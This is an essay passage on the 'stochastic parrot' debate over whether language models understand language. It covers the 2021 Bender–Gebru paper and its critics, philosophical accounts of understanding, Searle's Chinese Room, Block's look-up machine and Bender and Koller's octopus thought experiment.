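# Do language models understand? The stochastic-parrot debate and how AI-written literature reviews present it

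## The phrase "stochastic parrot" and the claims behind it

"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It describes the model as a mimic that strings words together by probability without understanding them. "Stochastic" means random. The computational linguist Emily Bender coined the phrase for a 2021 paper on the risks of such models, written with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within a few years the phrase had become shorthand for one side of the argument over whether language models understand language. People now use it for several claims, which differ in what could refute them.

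### How a language model works

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings, meaning that, given some text, it estimates how likely each possible token is to come next or to fill a gap. A token is usually a whole word if the word is common, or a piece of a word if it is rare.

Given the text "She put the kettle on", a language model splits it into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates every token's list, taking into account the tokens before it. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, change with the input, while the parameters, which determine how each layer calculates, stay the same. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mainly concerns, has 175 billion parameters.

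The network's final layer gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the score and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 3 for "stove", 2 for "table" and 1 for "roof". At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and just under 2%, so a low temperature favours the highest-scoring token. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

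The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the developers feed the network a large amount of text (570 gigabytes for GPT-3) and have it predict each token from the ones before. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. In the example, the penalty is 0.41 if the next token is "stove" and 2.41 if it is "roof". An algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection.

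A pretrained model continues text, so it may well continue a question with another question. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training it on examples of good answers, then on human ratings of its own answers, and increasingly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model still generates text by sampling, but the probabilities no longer simply reflect what people on the internet would have written next.

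The penalty in pretraining depends only on the network's guess, not on how the network arrived at it. A network could favour "stove" because it has stored that exact sentence, because "kettle" and "stove" often occur together, or because its activations represent a kitchen and its contents. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) write in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that everything that makes a continuation likely, from grammar and habit to world knowledge and the speaker's mood, "is collapsed into a single score". So the remark that a model "only predicts the next token" is true of pretraining but tells us very little about what the network does to predict well.

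### The 2021 paper

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" urges researchers to ask whether the benefits of ever larger models outweigh the drawbacks, and most of it is about subjects other than understanding. It begins with energy use. By one estimate it cites, training a single Transformer model (the network design behind nearly all current language models) with an automated search for the best architecture emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. It adds that the people hit hardest by climate change are rarely the ones whose languages the models serve.

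Bender and colleagues next discuss training text, which developers gathered in quantities too large to document afterwards, a problem the paper calls "documentation debt". A large collection is not necessarily varied. The text for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey two thirds of American Reddit users were men. Filters can reduce variety further. One widely used collection left out every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which Bender and colleagues argue also removed much of what LGBTQ people write for one another. Models pick up the biases in their training text. One study cited in the paper found that BERT, a 2018 Google model, linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words.

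Bender and colleagues then turn to the reader. Other researchers had asked GPT-3 who led the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, and it produced a paragraph-long career for Dmitry Utkin, with dates and commands. People who read such a paragraph imagine, as they do with any text, someone behind it who has beliefs and wants to convey something. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text has no such person behind it, so the reader supplies the coherence. Reading meaning into a system's output can do real damage. When a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

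"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ends this discussion by calling a language model a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilistic information about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The phrase "stochastic parrot" sums up a worry about readers and accountability. The paper offers little separate argument for the part about meaning, relying instead on a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller and on tests in which models lost their high scores once researchers removed accidental clues from the questions.

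Gebru and Mitchell led a team on the ethics of AI at Google. In late 2020, Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. Gebru asked for reasons, and that December the company ended her employment, which it described as a resignation. It fired Mitchell in February 2021.

The row made the paper famous before it was published, and criticism soon followed. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the language-processing researcher Yoav Goldberg endorsed most of the paper's content but had two complaints. The first was that the title asks whether models can be too big, but none of the dangers the paper describes depends on size. A small model can waste energy and learn from bad text as easily as a large one. Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a large collection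 doesn't guarantee quality, not that a collection can be too large. Goldberg seems right about the data, but his claim that size is irrelevant is less convincing for transparency. As one commenter pointed out, researchers can analyze a tiny model by brute force, while the largest models need several expensive processors just to run.

Goldberg's other complaint was political. He read "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as arguing that models should reflect the world as it should be, without mentioning the alternative of a model that reflects language as people use it. A model trained on text without slurs cannot help anyone detect abuse. Several readers objected that the paper describes risks and prescribes nothing, and Goldberg granted that little disagreement would remain if it were read that way. He did not dispute the description of language models as stochastic parrots, but wrote that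 "Smaller models are also stochastic parrots" as a point against the paper's emphasis on size.

### From a paper to a general label

Philosophers had compared language models to parrots a year earlier, in *Philosophers On GPT-3* (2020), a symposium that the philosophy website Daily Nous ran shortly after GPT-3 appeared. Regina Rini predicted that online exchanges would become so brief and routine that nobody would bother to check whether the other party was a human or "an all-electronic statistical parrot". Rini saw GPT-3 as an abstraction from the writing of millions of minds, so its output was not empty, and when it "speaks" the voice is ours. Justin Khoo's contribution was much closer to what Bender would write. Khoo argued that bots speak only as parrots do, because they have no communicative intentions (they do not want to bring anything about by saying something) and do not know what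 their words express. Khoo's purpose was to make the legal argument that free speech does not protect bots' output if bots do not really speak.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used another variant, "randomized parrots". Bender coined the version that became popular, "stochastic parrot". O'Toole (2022) confirmed this by asking her, and reported it in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

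The press coverage that Bender collected on a web page titled *Stochastic Parrots* shows how the phrase spread. The earliest articles, from December 2020, are about Gebru's exit from Google. By the spring of 2021, newspapers in Norway, Japan, India and Italy were covering the subject, mostly as a story about ethics, bias and corporate power. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people began to use the phrase apart from that story, and in 2023 a New Yorker cartoonist asked whether her toddler was a stochastic parrot. In January 2024 the American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "hallucination". Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* reproduces much of Ben Zimmer's column on the vote. Zimmer, who chaired the society's new-words committee, quotes Bender as saying that people who believe artificial general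 intelligence is coming hear the phrase as "an insult to the machines that they have anthropomorphized".

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot and so were his readers. The argument behind the joke is that humans also reuse phrases they learned from others, so if reuse rules out understanding, humans don't understand either. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* reports Bender's answer that people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them, and do it with communicative intent. This meets the objection only if intent alone separates people from parrots, since both recombine old material.

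### Three claims under one name

The 2021 definition has three parts, and each has since grown into a separate claim. The first part is that models stitch together sequences they have seen. This became the copying claim, that models only repeat or splice passages from their training text. The second is that they do so using probabilistic information about how the sequences combine. This became the surface-statistics claim, that models use only regularities in how words occur together and have no internal model of what the text describes. The third is that they do so without reference to meaning. This became the no-meaning claim, that nothing in a text-trained model links words to anything outside language, however well it performs.

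Bender and colleagues cite the best example of copying, a study in which researchers got a language model to reproduce personal information from its training text and found that larger models were more prone to this than smaller ones. This shows that models sometimes copy, but the claim is that they never do anything else. That claim is only worth discussing if it specifies how long the spliced passages are. If they are whole sentences, a single new and sensible sentence refutes it. If they can be single words, every writer who uses words from a dictionary is splicing too, so the claim doesn't rule anything out.

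The surface-statistics claim can be tested with a variation on the kettle example. If a story has removal men carry off the stove and then continues "She put the kettle on the", a model relying on the words that usually appear near "kettle" would still lean towards "stove". A model that kept track of the room would shift its probabilities to the floor or a packing case. Experimenters can look for such differences in a model's outputs and also in its activations. Zimmerman and colleagues call this claim the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", the view that token co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar symbolic patterns ultimately explain a model's behaviour. They limit it to shallow patterns, because if patterns at any level of abstraction counted, everything a model does would be pattern matching and the hypothesis would rule nothing out. They tested the hypothesis with descriptions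 of invented languages and rejected it, but they deny that their results show understanding of the human kind.

Even if a model handled every story about kettles correctly, someone could still hold the no-meaning claim. They could argue that the model has never seen a kettle and does not want tea, that nobody meant anything by its sentences, and that it connects the word "kettle" only to other strings of characters. Whether this is a deep fact or a stipulation depends on what one thinks meaning requires, and we can't settle it with test scores.

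Ordinary use of the phrase combines the claims behind it. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) explains it as a system that has learned to repeat what is most probable in a conversation and understands nothing of what it says, which joins a claim about statistics to a claim about meaning. Bender has also paired the label with a claim about performance. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told students at a lecture in November 2024 that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 ball. Taken literally, this is false and was false in 2024, because language models get better at mathematics with training and a Magic 8 ball does not. Perhaps she meant that nothing in the system aims at truth, but that is a different claim, and it could hold even for a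 model that was nearly always right.

In March 2026, David Manheim, a researcher who writes on AI risk, made the most thorough attempt to distinguish the uses of the phrase, and found seven. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, praised it as a model of how to argue, because most people who call AI a stochastic parrot never explain what they mean by "think" or "understand".

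| Manheim's version | What it asserts | Nearest of the three claims | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model only tallies which symbols follow which | Surface statistics, in its crudest form | False of neural language models |
| Unreasoning | The model lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning, whatever its output | Surface statistics | Hard to defend, unless one builds a particular process into the definition |
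| Optimization-artifact | Training yields brittle patterns that break on unfamiliar input | Surface statistics | Weaker with each generation of models |
| Frozen knowledge | A model with fixed parameters cannot revise its beliefs | None | Fails; at most a limit of current engineering |
| Social normative | Reasoning requires a speaker who answers for what it asserts | No meaning | Stands if one accepts the premise, but concerns social status and not ability |
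| Teleological | The model has no goals of its own | No meaning, in part | Dead, if meant as an empirical claim |
| Spiritual | Machines lack consciousness, or a soul | No meaning, in its most extreme form | Beyond refutation |

Manheim complains that the shared phrase allies people who disagree. Critics who think the models are simple use the same words as critics who think nobody can hold the models accountable, and when one group's argument is defeated, the other doesn't notice. The taxonomy is useful, but it has no separate entry for grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about, which is central to the no-meaning claim. It also omits the claim that models copy in the strict sense, perhaps because so few researchers would defend it.

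### What the authors now say

Two of the paper's four authors returned to the phrase in 2026. Mitchell, who had signed the paper "Shmargaret Shmitchell", said it describes a language model, not the larger systems that companies build around one, which may also search the web, run code or call other programs. She also rejected the copying claim, explaining that models learn numerical information about which pieces of text tend to follow which and are not designed to repeat text word for word. She sees the metaphor as a guard against inferring a human-like mind from human-like prose.

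This excludes most of what people now call "AI", so much of the phrase's popular use would be mistaken. It also fits poorly with a footnote in the 2021 paper, which considers a language model inside a larger system that steers its output. The footnote holds that steering does not amount to communicative intent, and that the question is whether the system or the organisation behind it is accountable for the truth of what it produces. By that standard, adding web search or a code interpreter changes nothing. The distinction between model and system also doesn't settle whether the phrase still applies after post-training, which alters the language model itself. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the metaphor no longer fits models trained to work through problems step by step, although they still resemble parrots in that nothing binds them to the truth.

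In a May 2026 post, Bender called the phrase a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. If so, experiments designed to refute "the stochastic parrot hypothesis" are testing something she never proposed.

One objection to the label is that if no observation could count against it, it cannot help anyone predict what a model will do. Knowing that a program is a stochastic parrot would not help someone guess whether it can translate a contract or find a bug, or give them a reason to expect it to fail. Singal makes a similar point about the phrase's use in public debate by calling it a "floating signifier".

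The objection is strong against the Magic 8 ball but weaker against "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," because a description can be useful without predicting performance. If nobody stands behind a paragraph, readers have reason to check it, however accurate it turns out to be, and to ask who will answer for its mistakes. That was the paper's practical advice in 2021. But the description can still be wrong. "Haphazardly stitching together" forms describes a mechanism, and researchers can check it by examining the network. "Without any reference to meaning" is also true or false, once someone has said what referring to meaning would take, but the paper and many of its critics start from different theories of that.

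## What it could mean for a machine to understand

Whether a language model understands depends partly on the model and partly on what "understand" means, and researchers haven't agreed on a meaning. Keyon Vafa, who tests what AI models have learned about the world, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that there is "definitely no consensus". In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues from cognitive science, philosophy and computer science set out the available accounts, without trying to create a consensus, so that people can say which account they are using.

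### The system and the target

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, so nobody can answer "Does S understand T?" without knowing what S and T are. "Does AI understand language?" leaves both vague. The target could be English grammar, the meanings of words or what a particular speaker means, and a system may do well on one and badly on another. The relevant kind of understanding may also change with the target, since understanding a programming language is not much like understanding a person.

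The system can be any of four things. A base system is a type of method or design, such as Transformer language models in general. A trained system is one model with fixed parameters, such as a given release of GPT-4. An embedded system is a trained system that can use outside resources while it runs, such as web search or a human coach. A distributed system is the trained system and its resources taken as a unit, and no single part has to understand on its own. If a person coaches GPT-4 through a logic puzzle, we can ask whether GPT-4 understands the puzzle with that help (embedded) or whether GPT-4 and the coach understand it together (distributed). We already ask the distributed kind of question about people, such as whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

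Much of the parrot debate mixes these levels. The argument that no model trained only on text can understand language is about base systems, so a single trained system that did understand would refute it. A test that GPT-3 failed is evidence about one trained system, but only weak evidence about its successors. When Mitchell uses the label narrowly, for the language model alone, it covers only the first two levels. In practice the line between levels is often blurry, because what looks like one model may be several, with software that sends each query to one of them.

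### Structure, performance, history and experience

On a model-based account, a system understands a target if it has the right things inside it, such as certain representations or algorithms. For AI, the usual candidate is a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and that the system's behaviour depends on. The condition about behaviour matters because we would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if they got most problems about gravity wrong, even if brain scans showed that their neurons encoded the law.

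On an ability-based account, understanding depends on what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use leads to such an account, in which someone who uses the word "bottle" appropriately in all sorts of situations understands it. The Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, applies similar thinking to intelligence. Philosophers disagree about which abilities count. Candidates include making predictions, solving problems and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

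Either account can add further requirements, such as one about the system's history. An image classifier might label a picture "class 949". The number has nothing to do with fruit, but it stands for strawberries because the training pictures in that class showed strawberries. Chen and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that gets to know a patient called Alex. There is a second Alex, whom the system has never met, but conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If the therapist understands the first Alex and not the second, the reason must lie in its past, because nothing in its structure or abilities distinguishes the two.

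Another possible requirement is subjective experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she uses the word correctly. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher quoted by the Harvard Gazette, seems to require both history and experience. She points out that we assume someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain, and says genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". Chen and colleagues doubt that understanding ever consists of experience. Perhaps one has to feel love to build an internal model of it, but then the understanding is in the model and the feeling is only the means of building it.

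In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) combines structure with performance. On this account, understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, a stable link between that model and the target system, and reliable predictions. Freeborn argues that current neural networks often meet this standard but fall short of the scientific ideal, because their internal models don't match the target system symbol for symbol, don't explicitly reduce it to simpler principles and do little to unify what they cover.

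### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues apply the accounts to two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of measured falls and returns the distance. EQUATION computes *d* = 0.5 × *g* × *t*², where *d* is the distance, *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For two seconds, it gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the falls measured for the table.

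Two scientists could agree on all of this and still disagree about which program understands falling objects better. "Dr Benchmark" thinks test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and picks LOOK-UP. "Dr Decode" thinks the score is only an indirect sign of understanding, and picks EQUATION because of what it has inside.

A model-based account favours EQUATION, because the program contains the relationship between time and distance. LOOK-UP contains only unconnected pairs of numbers. To adapt EQUATION to falls on the Moon, you could change one number, but LOOK-UP would need a new table of measurements made there.

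There is a case for preferring EQUATION even though its formula is, strictly speaking, false. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be accurate. Physicists learn a lot from frictionless planes, which don't exist, and some philosophers conclude that a falsehood can help us understand. Others reply that only the true part of the idealization helps. The true part of EQUATION's formula is that distance grows with the square of time, and on either view the formula can provide understanding despite the seven lost percentage points.

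An ability-based account favours LOOK-UP if the relevant ability is scoring well on this test, and EQUATION if it is coping with new cases. For a fall of 2.37 seconds, EQUATION returns 27.5 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing unless someone happened to time a fall of exactly that length. Most researchers use benchmark questions to learn about some more general ability, so the ability-based account that most people would defend also favours EQUATION.

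LOOK-UP does better on the requirement about history, because its entries come from real objects falling through air. That may be enough for some understanding of those falls, though hardly of gravity. Chen and colleagues don't specify where EQUATION came from, but presumably measurements shaped it at some point. If a program that generates formulas at random had produced EQUATION, someone who insists on the right history would have to deny that it understood anything, although its answers would be the same. Subjective experience doesn't distinguish the two programs, since presumably neither has any.

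### Evidence for understanding and what it consists of

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about whether a test score is evidence of understanding, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, or the understanding itself. On a model-based account, a score can only be evidence about what is inside the system. Ability-based accounts come closer to treating performance as understanding, but even there a particular score is a sample of a wider ability.

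Whether a test score is good evidence of understanding depends on who takes the test. A high mark on the bar exam is good evidence that a law student understands law, because people who get such marks have usually studied cases and can apply what they learned to new ones. The same mark from a language model doesn't support the same conclusion without some reason to think the model can also apply what it learned to new cases. The model may have seen the questions in training, or it may have picked up on patterns in the wording that happen to go with the right answers. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that errors can mislead too, because a system may fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

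If a simple classifier can extract a fact from a network's activations, the activations encode that fact in some form, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

### The Chinese Room

A program by Roger Schank's group at Yale could answer questions about short stories, such as whether a man ate his hamburger if it arrived burnt and he stormed out of the restaurant without paying. Some people claimed that the program literally understood the stories. The philosopher John Searle disputes this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching some symbols with others. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Without his knowing it, the symbols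 coming in are questions and the ones going out are answers, which are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* presents Searle's argument with two premises. The first is that if running the right program is enough for understanding, then there is a program that would make anything running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that running the right program isn't enough for understanding.

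Searle's argument is supposed to work for any program, although people often describe the room as a giant look-up table, and Chen and colleagues compare the man inside to LOOK-UP. Searle's rules could include the formula for falling objects, a complete grammar of Chinese or a simulation of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he says he would still understand nothing. If he is right, the ability-based account is wrong, and so is any model-based account on which the right computational structure is enough for understanding.

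The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rules and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle responds that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that a certain symbol meant "hamburger".

I don't think this works, as several philosophers have argued.

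If Searle memorized the system, it would be in his head, but it would not be Searle. The philosopher David Cole imagines the people outside asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers would not describe Searle's height or opinions. If anyone understands the questions, it is whoever the answers describe, and we cannot tell whether they do from the fact that Searle does not understand them.

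This shows only that the thought experiment fails to rule out understanding, not that anyone understands the questions. Searle complained that the one reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, when the dispute is over whether right answers are enough. That would be fair if the answers were the only reason, but we can also look at the rules. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that a Chinese speaker can ask for the sum of any two numbers. No finite book can list every sum, so the book in the room must contain a method for adding. Choi goes on to argue that wherever answers can be right or wrong, meaning just is the arrangement of operations that produces the right ones. Searle would reject that definition, and he could do so while accepting the point about addition.

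In a language model, the chip that multiplies the numbers corresponds to the man, and the parameters correspond to the rules. Nobody thinks the chip understands Chinese, so the question is about the parameters and what they compute, and imagining oneself as the chip doesn't help to answer it. Searle also held that any meaning in a computer's symbols is in the minds of its programmers and users. But the programmers of a neural network write a training procedure rather than the rules themselves, and they generally don't know what rules it has produced.

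Searle's Chinese Room argument already assumes perfect answers, so better answers can't refute it. When Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* says that language models have "fatally undermined" the Chinese Room, the case has to rest on what is inside the models. Giving the model a camera and arms wouldn't help either. Searle considered a robot and answered that the man in the room would simply receive more symbols. He thought the room lacked the causal powers of a brain, though he allowed that Martians made of different material might have them too. In 2010 he restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support that version.

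### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that converses by using a look-up table. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Suppose a large team lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, and the machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

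Block argued against the ability-based account, but he objected to a particular kind of processing, not to programs in general. He thought a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent in its own right. If his look-up machine makes a clever pun, though, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and so plays brilliant chess without coming up with any of the moves himself.

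Block's machine would be too large to build, but he answers that his argument needs it only to be logically possible. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, yet his machine would have it and lack intelligence. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Choi calculates that even conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000 would require 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

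Block is right about what intelligence consists of, but the objection affects what we can infer from a machine's conversation. No real machine can hold such a table, so a real machine that converses well on any subject must be doing something else. On this view, good conversation doesn't amount to understanding, but it is evidence against a pure look-up table. Block anticipated a machine with only a small table and some conversational tricks, which might do as well as a bored human in a test. That is a more realistic worry about language models than the full table.

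*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) proposes treating "it is only a look-up table" as the hypothesis to beat. The hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously because neural networks can memorize the answers to millions of randomly labelled items, where there is no rule to learn. Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey concludes that language models are not literally Block's machine. They memorize some passages word for word, but their storage is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes only that models do not always rely on look-up tables, so they may still do so in some cases. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that first memorized answers, like LOOK-UP, then learned a general method, like EQUATION, and finally dropped what it had memorized.

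A subtler sceptic would say that language models fill the gaps between memorized examples. If LOOK-UP has entries for two and three seconds, 19.6 and 44.1 metres, and draws a straight line between them, it gives 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives 30.6. That is close enough to pass many tests, but it involves no grasp of the law. The difference would show at 30 seconds, far beyond the end of the table. For language models, the corresponding test is a problem unlike anything in the training text, but it is hard to say how different the problem must be.

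### What each parrot claim denies

If the copying claim is true, language models don't understand even on an ability-based account. A model that could only repeat or splice passages would work like LOOK-UP, with text in place of distances, and would fail on any question its passages didn't cover. It would also lack the structure that a model-based account requires, but correct answers to new questions are enough to refute the claim without looking inside the model.

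According to the surface-statistics claim, language models don't understand text in the model-based sense. Test scores are only indirect evidence for or against this claim, even on questions like the one about the missing stove. The more direct test is to look for an internal model and check whether the output depends on it.

The no-meaning claim is compatible with a language model having both the structure and the abilities, but it also requires a history that connects words to the world. Some who make the claim say this connection takes communicative intent, and those who follow Searle's later work would add consciousness. The training text has a history that leads back to kettles and strawberries through the people who wrote it, however, and the dispute is over whether that indirect connection is enough.

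## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The no-meaning claim draws most of its support from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a paper that Bender wrote with Alexander Koller, another computational linguist, a year before the term "stochastic parrot" appeared in print. Bender and Koller (2020) argue that nothing can learn meaning from form alone, where form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or characters in a file. They say this holds "a priori", meaning that it follows from what the training data contain, so neither a larger model nor a higher test score could overturn it.

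### Expressions, intents and conventional meanings

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers might want to bring about by using an expression. *M* contains every pair (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*. If a guest says "It's cold in here" because she wants the window shut, the sentence is *e* and her wish is *i*. The same sentence belongs to other pairs too, since a tenant might say it to complain about the heating. Understanding, in this sense, is recovering *i* from *e*.

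Conventional meaning, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, lies between expressions and intents. It pairs each expression with a standing meaning *s* that stays the same whoever is speaking. The standing meaning of "It's cold in here" is roughly that the temperature is low where the speaker is. A listener who knows English understands this from the sentence, then uses the situation (an open window, a shivering guest) to work out what the speaker wants.

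Under these definitions, the argument is that meaning connects expressions to things outside language, but plain text contains only expressions. Nobody can learn a relation from examples that show only one side of it, so a system trained only on text cannot learn *M* or *C*. The argument applies to learners that start with no language. A person can learn a new word from a novel because she already knows what the words around it mean.

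Bender and Koller accept that text-only models can learn which words are similar, because words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts. A model can learn, for example, that "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday". They regard this as a reflection of meaning that is useful in applications but doesn't connect "cat" or "dog" to an animal.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad posed an older version of the problem, called "symbol grounding", in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every definition leads to more characters, never to the things the characters stand for. Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models instead compute with lists of numbers, which training arranges to reflect how people use words.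 They think the same problem still arises, because nothing in the arrangement obviously connects the numbers to the world.

Bender and Koller cite research on children to show that people need more than form to learn a language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. English-learning infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart by interacting briefly with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learned the names of objects from someone who was paying attention to the object with them, but not from a voice behind a screen.

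These studies are good evidence about children but weak support for the argument. Television pairs speech with pictures, so the Dutch children had more than form and still didn't learn. The Mandarin study was about distinguishing sounds, which is itself a matter of form. Both results suggest that small children need other people to learn a language, but neither shows what a very different learner could extract from trillions of words.

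### The octopus and the Java program

In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and text each other through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who has never seen either island, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he learns to predict B's replies. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A.

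O can manage small talk. If A remarks on the sunset, any friendly reply like the ones B used to send will do, because the details don't matter. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. He may notice that A uses these words much as she uses "mango" and "nail", and that B usually answered messages about those with praise, so he might reply "Cool idea, great job!" A might be satisfied, but Bender and Koller argue that she would be supplying all the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself. O can't give her useful advice, and if she survives, she will realize he isn't B.

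The octopus resembles the man in Searle's Chinese Room, but Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, while Bender and Koller expect the octopus to make mistakes.

In their second example, developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs, and then ask it to run a program and report the result. Bender and Koller agree that this test is ridiculous, and say that is the point, because the training data never show what Java code does. They make the same point about a model that has seen English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

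Bender and Koller also tested GPT-2 on the octopus's problems. They gave it a story in which a survivalist advises a man who has only sticks to defend himself against a bear, and took the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and "run faster to the store". Asked to continue "Three plus five equals", GPT-2 produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

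### Would the octopus have to fail?

The prediction about arithmetic proved wrong within the year. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave several of the same prompts to GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text, and it got the sums right. With careful prompting, it also gave reasonable advice about the bear. Bender responded that the thought experiment was meant to show what O's input lacks, not to test whether O could fool A.

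Julian Michael, a language processing researcher, examined this reply in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). Bender and Koller's thesis is that a text-only system cannot learn meaning, and from it they predict that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. O's troubles with the bear therefore illustrate the thesis but are not evidence for it. The prediction is also very weak because it does not specify which test the system would fail, so passing any number of tests cannot refute it.

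Michael is equally sceptical of the GPT-2 results. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a page that begins "Three plus five equals" might well be a joke or dialogue. A model could have the right sum available and still write something else. But he warns that either side can use this sort of reasoning as a general excuse for ignoring evidence.

The prediction follows from the thesis only if the gap in O's knowledge would eventually show in his replies. B knows about coconuts from handling them, but B's messages are strings of characters, and O is an expert on those. Bender and Koller answer that people constantly have new things to say about a changing world, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That would settle the matter if O could only memorize, but a learner that picks up general rules, as GPT-3 did for at least some arithmetic, doesn't need to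 store every case.

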